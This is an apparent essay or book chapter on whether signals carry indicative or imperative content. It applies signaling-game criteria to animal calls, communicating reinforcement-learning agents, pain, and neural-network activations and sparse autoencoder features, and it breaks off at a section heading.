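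Parents don't always feed the chicks that beg. Shana Caro and colleagues compared 143 bird species in 2016 and found that in good, predictable environments, chicks in worse condition beg more and parents prefer to feed them. In poor or unpredictable environments, parents pay less attention to begging and more to signs such as a chick's size. Parents in about a quarter of the species studied ignore begging.

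### The criteria applied to an eagle call and a begging call

The table shows how the criteria apply to the vervets' eagle call and to begging in the small example, where the parent has only the chick's need to consider.

| Criterion | Eagle call | Begging call |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Indicative, if listeners look around before choosing an escape | Undecided, since the model doesn't say who deliberates |
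| Amounts of information | Probably indicative, because listeners' responses vary so much | Both |
| What stays constant | Indicative, unless all the escapes count as taking cover | Neither, because need and food are both fixed |
| Private information | Indicative, because listeners know their own position | Either |
| Functional content | Both | None, because begging leaves the chick worse off |
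| Direction of fit | Both | Either |

The vervet eagle call has both directions of fit, indicative and imperative, because young vervets correct both when they give the call and how they respond to it. Infants give eagle calls to pigeons and falling leaves, and become more selective as they grow up. They also take months to respond to others' calls as adults do.

For begging, direction of fit fails for a different reason. Feeding a chick removes the need it was signaling, whereas escaping from an eagle doesn't make the eagle disappear. A chick that stops calling after a meal may therefore have stopped because "I'm hungry" is no longer true or because the parent has obeyed "feed me."

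The data favour an indicative reading of the eagle call, though it could still be an order to take cover. The tits' snake call is more clearly indicative, because nestlings and adults respond to it differently and only the presence of a snake explains both responses. The squirrels' calls could be either indicative or imperative.

Begging would look more indicative if parents also used private information. Suppose food is harder to find on some days, and only the parent knows this. The same begging would then reveal the same need but bring different amounts of food. The differences between species suggest that parents' circumstances matter in this way, but testing this would require comparing the same parents' responses to the same calls when food is plentiful and when it is scarce.

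## Signals between reinforcement learning agents

A biologist can replay a call to a bird but can rarely control what else the bird knows. That control is easier with artificial agents, because a researcher can save a trained agent and give it the same signal many times, changing one other input each time.

In research on emergent communication, neural networks learn a shared task and can send each other symbols that have no meaning at first. They usually learn by reinforcement, like the players with urns. *GlossoGen* (2026) traces this research to Lewis's signaling games through computer models of language evolution from the 1990s.

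Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which the sender sees a picture of a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 signals. The receiver sees the signal and a picture of another digit, and both agents get a reward of 1 if the receiver gives the sum of the two digits. The receiver needs its own digit as well as the signal, just as Revere needed to know his own task when the sexton reported the route. If the sender has a different signal for each digit and all digits are equally likely, a signal carries about 3.3 bits about the sender's digit but only 0.7 bits about the receiver's answer.

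Agents often fail to learn a code like this. They can get stuck in something like a pooling equilibrium, where the sender picks symbols at random and the receiver ignores them. Eccles and colleagues point out that in some tasks the receiver should ignore even a signal that carries a little information, so agents can't always escape by making the signal gradually more informative.

### Positive signaling and positive listening

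If agents earn more with a channel than without one, they are probably using it, but the reward doesn't show how. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signaling if its signals depend statistically on its observations or its own acts. It shows positive listening if some signal from another agent makes it behave differently than it would with no signal.

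They compare several measures, two of which come from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's signal, m, and its own later act, a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ].

Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, but a is the receiving agent's act. It is the same quantity as the lanterns' information about what Revere will do. For both measures, the researcher counts how often each signal and act occur together over many games.

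The third measure, causal influence of communication (CIC), requires an intervention. The researcher takes a single game, changes the signal while leaving everything else the same, and records how the probabilities of the receiver's acts change:

CIC = Σ p(m) × p(a | do(m)) × log [ p(a | do(m)) / p(a) ].

The researcher then averages the results over many games. CIC closely resembles Calcott and colleagues' average control, which weights each signal by its frequency across all states. Lowe and colleagues' algorithm instead weights each signal by the probability that the sender would choose it in that particular game. Followed literally, the algorithm gives 0 for any sender that never varies its signal within a game, including a sexton who always hangs the right number of lanterns. Giving all the signals equal weight avoids this problem.

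Researchers have also used these ideas to train agents. According to Eccles and colleagues, Jaques and colleagues rewarded senders for signals that influenced other agents. Eccles and colleagues encourage the sender to use all its signals about equally often overall, but to choose less randomly in any given situation. They also encourage the receiver to act differently than it would without the signals. Encouraging the receiver this way is only meant to get communication started, because most ways of reacting to signals don't help with the task.

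Reinforcement learning alone does not always produce useful signals. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) found that agents trained this way did little better than guessing when each had to name the category of the other's picture. In their own method, each agent learns to compress its observation into a form from which it can reconstruct the original, and sends the compressed version. These signals carry information about what the sender sees even before any receiver has learned to respond to them.

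### Signals that predicted an act but influenced nobody

In Lowe and colleagues' main experiment (2019), two agents whose interests only partly overlapped played one-round games. Each agent had 2, 4 or 8 possible acts and 4, 6 or 10 signals, and could see both sets of payoffs. The agents sent their signals one after the other and then acted at the same time.

The agents did not learn to communicate when the payoffs were the same in every round, but when the payoffs changed at random between rounds, they began to send signals that predicted their own next acts. An observer could easily have concluded that the agents were announcing their plans.

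To test this, Lowe and colleagues trained other agents in the same way but replaced every signal with a random one before the receiver saw it. They also tried two changes to the networks. The table shows the average speaker consistency in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

| Training | 2 acts each | 4 acts each | 8 acts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver sees random signals | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
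| No training for the signals | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for signals and acts | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Signals that never reached the other agent predicted the sender's act about as well as signals that did. The agents also earned almost the same rewards in both cases, 1.43 and 1.42 in the smallest games. Changing the signal had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. (By the formula, a signal with no effect has a CIC of 0, but the reported minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of signals, which is 1.386 for four. The average in the smallest games was 1.408, only 0.022 higher.)

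The result comes from the networks' design. Each agent had a single network with one output for its act and another for its signal. To choose an act, the network had to learn to distinguish games that called for different acts. The signal output used the same internal layers, so it tended to distinguish the games in the same way, even without training of its own. The receivers had little use for the signals, because they could predict the other agent's act about as well from the payoffs alone.

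The signals were a by-product, like the duplicate signal in Calcott and colleagues' organism. Lowe and colleagues suspect that this could happen whenever agents use shared layers to choose their signals and acts, though they don't claim that it happens often.

### Why these measures don't separate assertions from directives

Assertions and directives are useful only with both positive signaling and positive listening. Whether the sexton reports the route or tells Revere where to go, the lanterns depend on what the sexton has seen, and Revere's behaviour depends on the lanterns. Lowe and colleagues note that an agent might signal to get another agent to do something, to share an observation or to reveal its own past acts, and they call for new measures to evaluate these possibilities.

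Speaker consistency doesn't help distinguish indicative from imperative content, because it concerns the sender's own next act. The receiver may have to adapt to that act without being able to change it, so the act can be much like a state for the receiver. But a signal about the act can also be ambiguous between the two kinds of content. If exactly one of two riders has to go, "I'm going" and "you stay" have the same effect.

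Instantaneous coordination is more useful, though Lowe and colleagues criticise it. In their counterexample, each agent has two acts and the sender always truthfully signals which one it will choose. The receiver looks at its own payoffs and chooses the best reply. Because the payoffs are random, four kinds of game are equally likely.

| Best reply to the sender's act 1 | Best reply to the sender's act 2 | Share of games | Effect of the signal |
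|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | Act 1 | ¼ | None |
| Act 2 | Act 2 | ¼ | None |
| Act 1 | Act 2 | ¼ | The receiver does the same as the sender |
| Act 2 | Act 1 | ¼ | The receiver does the opposite |

After either signal, the receiver chooses each act in half of the games, so instantaneous coordination is 0. Yet in the last two kinds of game, the signal determines the receiver's act. If the signals have equal weight, CIC is 1 bit in those games and 0 in the others, so it averages ½ bit.

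Lowe and colleagues regard this as a flaw in instantaneous coordination, because the measure misses a receiver that is clearly listening. But the difference between the two measures shows that the receiver combines the signal with something else it knows, as the receiver of an assertion does. The sender in this game can also see the receiver's payoffs, so it could work out the best reply and signal that instead. If the receiver simply followed these signals, both measures would be 1 bit, and the signals would look like directives.

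### What researchers measured in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly test whether agents communicate at all, and they don't always use the 2019 terms the same way. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) measures positive listening by how much more reward agents earn when they can communicate. It measures speaker consistency by how similar the signals are when agents see the same kind of event, so the term no longer refers to the sender's next act.

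In one game, agents search a grid for prey. In a sample run, one agent finds the prey and sends a signal, and another immediately turns round and heads towards the prey. The signal could mean "the prey is here" or "come here", so it is ambiguous in the same way as the hen's food call in Millikan's example.

Language models already know human languages, so researchers who want to study new codes have to limit what the models can send. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models exchange lists of ten numbers before playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then calculated a form of instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between the most frequent number an agent received and the action it took.

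In games played only once, there was a statistically significant link between the numbers an agent received and what it did in 21 of 60 cases when the models were told to communicate. The link appeared in 23 of 57 cases when they were asked for numbers with no mention of communication, and in none of 53 when a computer program supplied random numbers. The models therefore seem to have responded even to numbers that weren't intended as signals. However, the second agent saw the first agent's numbers before writing its own, so when the first agent was the receiver, its own numbers could have affected both what it received and what it did. Changing the numbers in transit would rule this out.

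These results don't show what the numbers meant. In a game where both players receive 5 if they cooperate, 65% of the numbers OpenAI's GPT-4o sent were 5s. A 5 could mean "I will cooperate", "cooperate" or "5 is the best payoff". Buscemi and colleagues say the numbers' role is unclear.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, changed the signals in transit between agents that send each other internal network states instead of text. They compared the receiver's accuracy when it got the sender's states for the question it was answering, the sender's states for a different question, or nothing. On one set of maths problems, signals for the right question lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point compared with no signal. Signals for the wrong question lowered it by 6.17 points, so using the right question recovered 5.17. The receiver was therefore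 sensitive to the signals even though their overall effect was close to zero. This experiment varies the signal and keeps the receiver's other information the same. To find out what the receiver combines the signal with, a researcher would have to keep the signal the same and vary the other information.

When agents use English, researchers can also classify the wording. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) counts sentences that begin with a verb from a fixed list, such as "go" or "attack". By this measure, 74% of one model's signals and 52% of another's contained an imperative. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts what language models say in the game Among Us into Searle's classes of speech act. It also describes older languages for software agents, whose designers labelled each signal in advance with a type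 such as "inform" or "request". None of these methods works for symbols that agents invent. Even in English, grammar can be misleading, since "There's a monster behind you" may have the same effect as "run".

### A proposed test that changes what the receiver knows or wants

A more direct test would hold the signal fixed, vary the receiver's private information or goal, and see whether the receiver acts differently. This test is a proposal, not an established method.

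Suppose two networks learn the game in which Revere has to meet the British on some nights and avoid them on others. The sender sees both the British route and the task, while the receiver sees only the task. With two signals, the agents can succeed every time in either of two ways, which earn the same reward. The sender can report the route and let the receiver work out where to go, or it can work out where the receiver should go and signal that place.

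If the agents learned with a separate urn for each combination of inputs, they would be equally likely to end up with either kind of code. As in Zollman's game, swapping the names of the signals in half the cases (here, on the nights when Revere has to avoid the British) turns one kind into the other. Neural networks might learn one kind more often than the other.

After training, the researcher stops the networks from learning, keeps the signal the same and changes the task that the receiver sees. The table gives the expected results, with equal weights for CIC.

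| What the agents have learned | Instantaneous coordination | CIC | Does the act change with the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender reports the route | 0 | 1 bit | Yes |
| The sender names the place | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| The receiver ignores the signal | 0 | 0 | Possibly |

As the last row shows, a receiver that ignores the signal may still change its act when its task changes. That change is not evidence about the signal, so the researcher also has to measure CIC.

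The test would also make Huttegger's deliberation criterion easier to apply, because one of the two networks has to combine the route with the task, and the test would show which one.

In this game, each signal occurs with both tasks during training, so the receiver has seen every combination of signal and task. This matters because networks can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those in training. Lowe and colleagues therefore warn that if agents do worse after a researcher removes their signals, this does not prove that the signals were useful.

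Some orders, such as "avoid them", would look like assertions in this test, so the researcher should vary the receiver's information and goal separately. An obedient receiver's response to "avoid them" would change if it saw the British take a different route, but not if its own goal changed. Its response to a report would change with its goal.

Disobedience could also confuse the results. If Revere now wants to avoid the British, he might go to the shore because he takes the lantern as a report that they are coming by land, or because he takes it as an order to go to the road and disobeys. With more than two possible places, a researcher could check whether he reliably goes to the one that best suits his new goal, as he should if he has understood a report.

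### A proposed test that swaps the receivers

Another test would apply the two swaps from Zollman's game to trained networks. One sender would learn to signal to two receivers with different jobs. The researcher would then swap the receivers' signals and, in a separate trial, their jobs. As with the lanterns, if the signals are assertions, only the job swap should cause failures, and if they are directives, only the signal swap should.

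This works only if both receivers share a code, which is less likely in larger games. Suppose there are n states, n signals and n acts, and each state requires a different act from each receiver. The sender can then use n! different codes with each receiver, so there are (n!)² ways to succeed every time. Only n! of these have the sender give both receivers the same signal in every state, and only n! have both receivers follow the same rule. Each kind makes up half of the total with two states, but only 1 in 120 with five. In the ways that are of neither kind, each receiver has at least partly its own code, and both swaps cause failures.

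The researcher could make a shared code more likely by training the agents with a public channel, which favours assertions. Using the same network for both receivers, as Hu and Krishnamachari do for their agents, would favour directives if the network had no information about which receiver's role it was filling.

### Has anyone run these tests?

No published study appears to have used either test to tell assertions from directives, although some have come close. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) gave language models a standard signal about either mutual benefit or self-interest and varied what the other player had done in the previous round. The signal's effect depended on the other player's recent behaviour. This design resembles the first test, but both players know what happened in the previous round, so that information is not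 private. The study also measured how likely the models were to switch acts between rounds, not which act they chose.

For the second test, *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tries to detect private codes by comparing how a signal's intended receiver and an uninvolved agent in the same position respond to it.

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when agents get a new partner. Pairs of agents took turns as sender and receiver in a game with two states and two acts. The sender could not see what the receiver did, and neither agent knew in advance which act suited which state. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs in all 1,000 runs succeeded every time. But in about half of the rounds, the sender would have responded to its own signal differently from the receiver.

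In the lantern example, suppose the sexton and Revere take turns in the belfry. The sexton hangs one lantern for land and Revere hangs two, but each has learned to read the other's code, so they always understand each other. If Dawes joins them, however, he can't read both men's signals with one code.

When a third agent joined the pairs, the average reward was still only 0.80 out of a possible 1 after another 10,000 rounds. Groups of three who had all played with each other from the start nearly always developed a common code, and their average reward reached 0.99 after a fourth agent joined. Adding new partners can therefore show whether agents share a code, but not whether its signals are assertions or directives in this game, because each state still requires the same act from every receiver.

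## Signals between the parts of one organism or one network

Agents that learn to communicate are separate networks, so it is obvious which one sends a signal and which one receives it, but sender and receiver are harder to tell apart inside a single animal or network. When a monkey sees an eagle and runs for cover, activity passes from its eyes through its brain to its legs, and a biologist could call almost any stage a signal.

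### What makes a part a sender or a receiver

*Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) describes Lewis's model as a division of labour in which the sender acts as the receiver's eyes and the receiver as the sender's hands. An animal also has to match its acts to states, and its senses and muscles may be far apart. To do this by signaling, it needs one part with a rule for producing signals and another with a rule for responding to them. The results must feed back on both rules, through evolution or learning. Without feedback to the sender, there is only a cue, such as a cloud, which forms the same way whatever people infer from it.

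Some internal receivers have no sender. Cells have machinery that reads DNA and builds proteins, but Godfrey-Smith argues that nothing writes the DNA. Sequences arise by mutation, and those that are useful to read remain because the organisms carrying them survive. He compares their content to that of a remembered song or routine, which specifies what to do rather than how things are. If he is right, the genome is something like a set of directives without a sender.

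Planer and Godfrey-Smith favour extending the model to signals within an organism, but they warn that not everything downstream of a signal is a receiver. Hormones fit the model fairly well, and neurons fit it less well because they create new patterns of activity as well as passing activity along. Planer and Godfrey-Smith therefore treat being a sender-receiver system as a matter of degree. A diary entry is a clear signal from an earlier self to a later one, but a changed connection between two neurons might affect later behaviour without anything reading it. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain's memory is more like the diary entry or the changed connection.

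An internal signal may also coordinate acts with each other instead of with a state. The cox of a rowing boat calls the stroke so that the rowers pull together, which requires no private knowledge. Godfrey-Smith compares the cox to a central pattern generator, a circuit of neurons that produces a rhythm. Such signals look like pure directives, like the sexton's signal when he chose between two interchangeable riders, but Godfrey-Smith notes that they do not fit Lewis's original model.

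Cao (2014, *Signaling in the Brain*) asks which parts of the brain could be senders and receivers. Neurons are the usual candidates, with their electrical pulses as the signals. Cao points out that synapses, the junctions between neurons, fit the sender-receiver model better, and that other cells such as astrocytes might also be signaling. This leaves open whether signaling is still the best model of how the brain works.

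According to *Evolving Enactivism*, which argues for explaining neural activity without content, Cao had earlier allowed that areas of the brain may exchange meaningful information of a minimal kind, but concluded that only whole organisms are both flexible and competent. A receiver is competent if it can use signals to get rewards from its surroundings and flexible if it has some freedom in how it responds, and a single neuron seems to have little of either quality.

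Flexibility should not be required of every receiver. Revere follows a fixed rule in the original lantern game, so he would fail this requirement. The requirement also favours indicative content, because a directive needs a receiver that must always do the same thing on getting a signal. Competence is a better reason for doubt, because a neuron has no payoff separate from the whole animal's. But the sexton and Revere also share one payoff, and what matters in the model is whether that payoff changes each side's rule.

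### Is pain a command?

In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein apply the signaling game to signals inside the body. They argue that pain signals are mostly imperative because very different conditions cause pain but call for much the same response.

A small game, with payoffs chosen for illustration, shows what this argument requires. Suppose one of a person's ankles is sprained, about to twist, overworked or healing, which gives eight equally likely states. The nervous system can send a pain from the left ankle or the right, and the person then protects one ankle. Both the nervous system and the person receive 1 if the protected ankle is the one in trouble and 0 otherwise.

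In a signaling system, a pain in the left ankle leaves four states possible but leads to only one act. It carries 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the state and the single bit needed to identify the act. The pain is imperative if content is measured by the share of the needed information it carries, since it carries a third of the information about the state and all of the information about the act. If content is measured in raw bits, the pain is both indicative and imperative, because it carries 1 bit about each.

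Whether a signal's content is judged indicative or imperative by shares depends on how the modeller divides up states and acts. For example, people with a painful ankle might protect it by using crutches half the time, when they have them at hand, and by limping the other half.

| States | Acts | Share for states | Share for acts | Verdict by shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four conditions for each ankle | Protect left, protect right | ⅓ | 1 | Imperative |
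| Four conditions for each ankle | Limp or use crutches, for each ankle | ⅓ | ½ | Imperative |
| Trouble on the left, trouble on the right | Protect left, protect right | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Trouble on the left, trouble on the right | Limp or use crutches, for each ankle | 1 | ½ | Indicative |

An imperativist could reply that "trouble" is not a real kind of state, because a sprain and a tired muscle have little in common except that both call for protection. But limping and using crutches also have little in common, except that both help an ankle in trouble. If one side may group different acts or states into a single category, so may the other.

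Comparing raw bits can favour the imperative reading of pain if something besides the injury affects the pain. People sometimes feel no pain from an injury until they are out of danger. Suppose that an ankle is injured half the time, that danger suppresses the pain of a quarter of injuries, and that the person rests if and only if the ankle hurts. The pain then carries about 0.55 bits about the injury and 0.95 bits about resting. But if the modeller counts the danger as part of the state, the pain also carries 0.95 bits about the state.

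In *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action*, Coninx (2020) criticises Klein's stronger claim that being in pain is nothing more than receiving a command. Klein first held that pains are commands not to move in some way. David Bain and Maura Tumulty objected that pain and action are not linked closely enough for this view to work. Klein's later formula is "Keep B from E (with priority P)!", where B is a body part, E is something to keep it from, such as bearing weight, and P accounts for how intense the pain feels.

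Coninx argues that the new version still fails in two ways. First, some emotions have the same protective role, so the command alone is not enough to make an experience a pain. Second, no single type of act unites pains, which call for acts as different as withdrawing a foot and keeping sunburned skin away from contact. The first objection does little to weaken the claim about signals, since pain and fear could both be directives. The second matters more because it is the problem in the bottom row of the table.

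The deliberation criterion gives imperativists better support. As Coninx presents their view, pain makes people want to act without first deliberating, though they can choose how and when to act on the urge. If pain only reported damage, even damage felt as bad, the person would still have to work out how to respond. However, some patients report pain that does not seem to move them to act at all, and philosophers still disagree about whether imperativism can explain this.

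Another objection is that if pain is an order to protect an ankle, taking a painkiller seems unreasonable, because it silences the order without carrying it out. Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, replies that pain is often like spam, because it keeps repeating orders that people have already carried out or can't carry out. These orders take up attention and disturb sleep, so it is reasonable to silence them.

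Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward argued that an unpleasant experience is a command to have less of that same experience. Martínez replies that a pain that drove our ancestors to get rid of it would have helped them only by getting them to deal with threats to the body. This argument from functional content supports treating pain in an ankle as a command about the ankle rather than about the pain. It does not rule out treating the pain as a report about the ankle, because protecting an ankle helps only if it is damaged or at risk.

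### Two layers as sender and receiver

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and passes on the results, its activations. Training changes all the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the network's errors. One can treat an earlier layer as the sender, its activations as the signal and the later layers as the receiver.

The lantern game fits into a network with two weights. Let the input be 1 for a land attack and −1 for a sea attack, and let the correct output be the same number. The first layer multiplies the input by s to produce the activation, and the second multiplies the activation by r to produce the output. If the two attacks are equally likely, the average squared error is

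L(s, r) = (sr − 1)².

The loss is 0 whenever sr = 1. With s = r = 1, the activation is 1 for land and −1 for sea, which is the familiar code. With s = r = −1, the first layer reverses the code by swapping the two values, and the second layer swaps them back.

Suppose both layers receive −L as their payoff. At a local minimum (s\*, r\*), no nearby pair of weights has a lower loss, including pairs that differ only in s or only in r. So neither layer can gain by a small change alone, and the minimum is also a local Nash equilibrium. The same holds if s and r each stand for millions of weights.

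An equilibrium need not be a local minimum of the loss. At s = r = 0, the activation is always 0 and the second layer's output doesn't depend on it. Changing either weight alone leaves the loss at 1, so this is a pooling equilibrium, but a small increase in both weights together lowers the loss.

Gradient descent, the usual method of training, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. In small steps it follows

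ds/dt = 2(1 − sr)r and dr/dt = 2(1 − sr)s.

If s + r starts above 0, the network ends with a version of the familiar code, and if it starts below 0, with a version of the reversed code. If the sum is exactly 0, both weights shrink towards the pooling equilibrium. Populations of senders and receivers divided in a similar way under the replicator dynamics. The equations also include the feedback that separates signals from cues, because the change in s depends on r, which represents how the second layer uses the activation.

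Training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. For two separate networks playing a signaling game, *Emergent Communication* (2022) measures how far the receiver is from its best response. If the receiver has to estimate the state from the signal, the loss is

H(state | signal) + average of D(p(state | signal) ‖ receiver's estimate),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the uncertainty that the sender's code leaves, and the second is 0 when the receiver's estimates are the best possible. For example, if the sexton hangs the wrong number of lanterns a quarter of the time, the first term is 0.81 bits. If Revere is 90% sure of what the lanterns indicate when he should be only 75% sure, the second term adds 0.13.

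### Difficulties in dividing a network

The equilibrium condition is too easy to satisfy. If we put every second weight of a network in one group and the rest in another, a local minimum of the loss would still be a local equilibrium between the groups, although neither would be a sender. So the other conditions have to identify the sender and receiver. The sender must come before the receiver, and its influence on the receiver must pass through the signal.

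Even these conditions allow many divisions. A simple chain of 12 layers can be cut in 11 places, and whether a middle layer belongs to the sender or the receiver depends on the cut. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, so information may pass from the earlier part to the later one without going through the layer at the cut. The signaling game does not determine which units are the right ones, just as it does not for neurons and synapses.

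One gradient updates both sides of the network, and the formula for changing s uses the value of r directly, whereas players with urns adjust separately after a success. This difference in how the two sides arrive at an equilibrium doesn't affect whether they are at one. Layers also have no interests of their own, but Lewis's players don't have separate interests either, since they share the same ones.

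The difference between a signal and a cue matters more for researchers who train a probe, a small extra network that reads information from the activations of a trained network. Training the probe doesn't change the earlier layers, so the activation is a cue for the probe, even if it is a signal for the network's own later layers. A probe that can read the British route from an activation is like the spy watching the belfry.

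Several later parts of a network may take the same activation as input. This need not be a problem, because Zollman's game also had more than one receiver, and a public signal to receivers with different jobs favoured assertions. But later parts can respond to different components of an activation, much as Revere and Dawes watched different windows, so a researcher would have to find out what each part responds to before treating them as receivers of one signal.

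The hardest problem is that most layers produce further activations rather than actions. Planer and Godfrey-Smith say that signals inside an organism serve computation at least as much as transmission. In their example, an animal stores the time since it hid each piece of food as the strength of a connection between neurons. It can compare two strengths to find out which piece it hid more recently, and the result is another internal state.

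If the modeller counts only the network's final output as an act, comparing amounts of information produces a pattern that has little to do with commands. Suppose a deterministic network decides whether a digit is odd or even, and all ten digits are equally likely. An early activation that identifies the digit carries 3.3 bits about the digit and 1 bit about the output. A late activation that separates only odd from even carries 1 bit about each. On this measure, signals closer to the output change from mainly indicative to equally indicative and imperative, but never become mainly imperative.

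### What recent philosophy requires of a representation

Philosophers writing about neural networks in 2025 and 2026 have mostly asked when an activation represents something at all. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which researchers use the word "represent". At the first, an activation represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be useful or in a usable format. At the third, the system must actually use it.

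The later levels capture something the first one misses, though Baker and colleagues don't consider them more correct. Someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will at first reach the wrong way, even though their visual system carries as much information about where things are as before. Information alone therefore can't explain why the reach is a mistake, just as it couldn't explain Revere's mistake when he read the lanterns backwards.

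In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that correlation can't determine what an activation represents, because any activation correlates with many things at once. If a horse in poor light sometimes produces the activation that dogs usually produce, correlation doesn't show whether the activation represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. They instead explain what an activation represents by its function and by the later parts of the network that use it. Following Nicholas Shea, they allow that training can supply such functions without an evolutionary history.

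Other accounts also combine information and use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when an activation represents a property: the activation must correlate with the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts information and use as conditions that help determine content, but treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a test of the whole theory. Researchers find out how a network uses an activation by altering the activation and looking for changes in the output.

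These conditions help separate signals from idle correlations, but a signal can meet all of them and still be ambiguous between a report and an instruction. In the two-weight network, the activation correlates with the route, the second layer uses it, and a faulty first layer could produce the wrong activation. The activation also determines the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) leaves open whether a vector's content depends on its relation to inputs, to outputs or to other representations. Here, the activation's relation to the input suggests that it is a report, while its relation to the output suggests that it is an instruction.

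### Which criteria still apply

The private-information criterion applies best to signals within one system. Suppose an engineer joins the sender and receiver of the digit-adding game into one network, with the second picture entering halfway through. The activation from the first picture still identifies the first digit, while the output also depends on the second, so the activation is indicative for the same reason as before. The criterion of constancy across receivers also applies if a researcher can show that two later parts respond to the same activation.

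Applying functional content to a network only requires replacing evolution with training and using a baseline in which the activation never changes. In a simple chain, the activation's functional content usually includes both the input and the output, so it explains why the network keeps the activation but doesn't settle whether the activation's content is indicative or imperative.

The deliberation criterion applies only after someone has chosen where to cut between sender and receiver. In the network for odd and even digits, the signal is indicative if the cut is early, because the later layers work out the answer, and imperative if the cut is late, because the sender has already done so. The discretion criterion can't classify the signal even after a cut is chosen, because trained layers follow fixed rules on both sides of every cut.

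Direction of fit works least well here, because training doesn't single out either side as the one to correct. After an error in the two-weight network, the gradient changes s in proportion to r and r in proportion to s. The layer with the smaller weight therefore changes more, whether an observer reads the activation as a report or as an order.

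## Describing a network feature by its inputs or by its outputs

A layer's whole activation contains too much to interpret as one signal, so researchers usually study smaller parts of it. Single neurons are awkward for this because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to break a language model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For an activation x, it calculates

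a = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂a + b₂,

where a lists the strength of each feature, σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and x̂ is a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to bring x̂ close to x.

An autoencoder may find tens of thousands of features, but it doesn't name them. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a feature's weights in W₁ determine which activations switch it on, while its weights in W₂ determine what it adds to the activation when it is on. A researcher can therefore name a feature after the texts that activate it or after what changes in the output when it becomes stronger. At first glance, the input description seems indicative and the output description imperative.

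### Two descriptions of one feature

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to describe a feature. A language model writes the description in all three, but it is given different evidence in each.

- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
- VocabProj uses the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the feature's direction favours or disfavours most, according to the weights that produce the model's output.
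- TokenChange uses the tokens whose scores change most when researchers amplify the feature in 32 random texts.

They then tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model was given the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. In the output test, a language model was given three sets of texts, one written with the feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and had to pick the set that fitted the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

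The tests covered 4,160 autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, as well as 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. MaxAct did better on the input test, and the two output-centric methods did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. For Gemma-2, combining methods beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

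One feature activates mainly on sentences about business competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Its inputs and outputs together suggest that it is a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

Output descriptions can even help find a feature's inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the output descriptions of features that had not activated on any text in a large collection. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer, but only 9.1% of those from the MLP blocks inside the layers.

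The two descriptions often differ. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features, they found 41% similar and 13% unrelated. In the rest, the output description was more general or covered a different aspect of the feature. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tests both descriptions and then revises them. Among 215 features with two well-supported descriptions, 29.3% had descriptions with the same meaning, 63.7% had descriptions with different but related meanings, and 7% had descriptions with no clear connection. The table gives some of their examples.

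| What activates the feature | What amplifying it promotes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Same meaning |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | Related |
| Currencies | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" | Related |
| Eligibility for programmes | "apply", "file" | Related |
| "Progress" and similar words | "whilst", "enquiry" | None established |

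### Input features and output features

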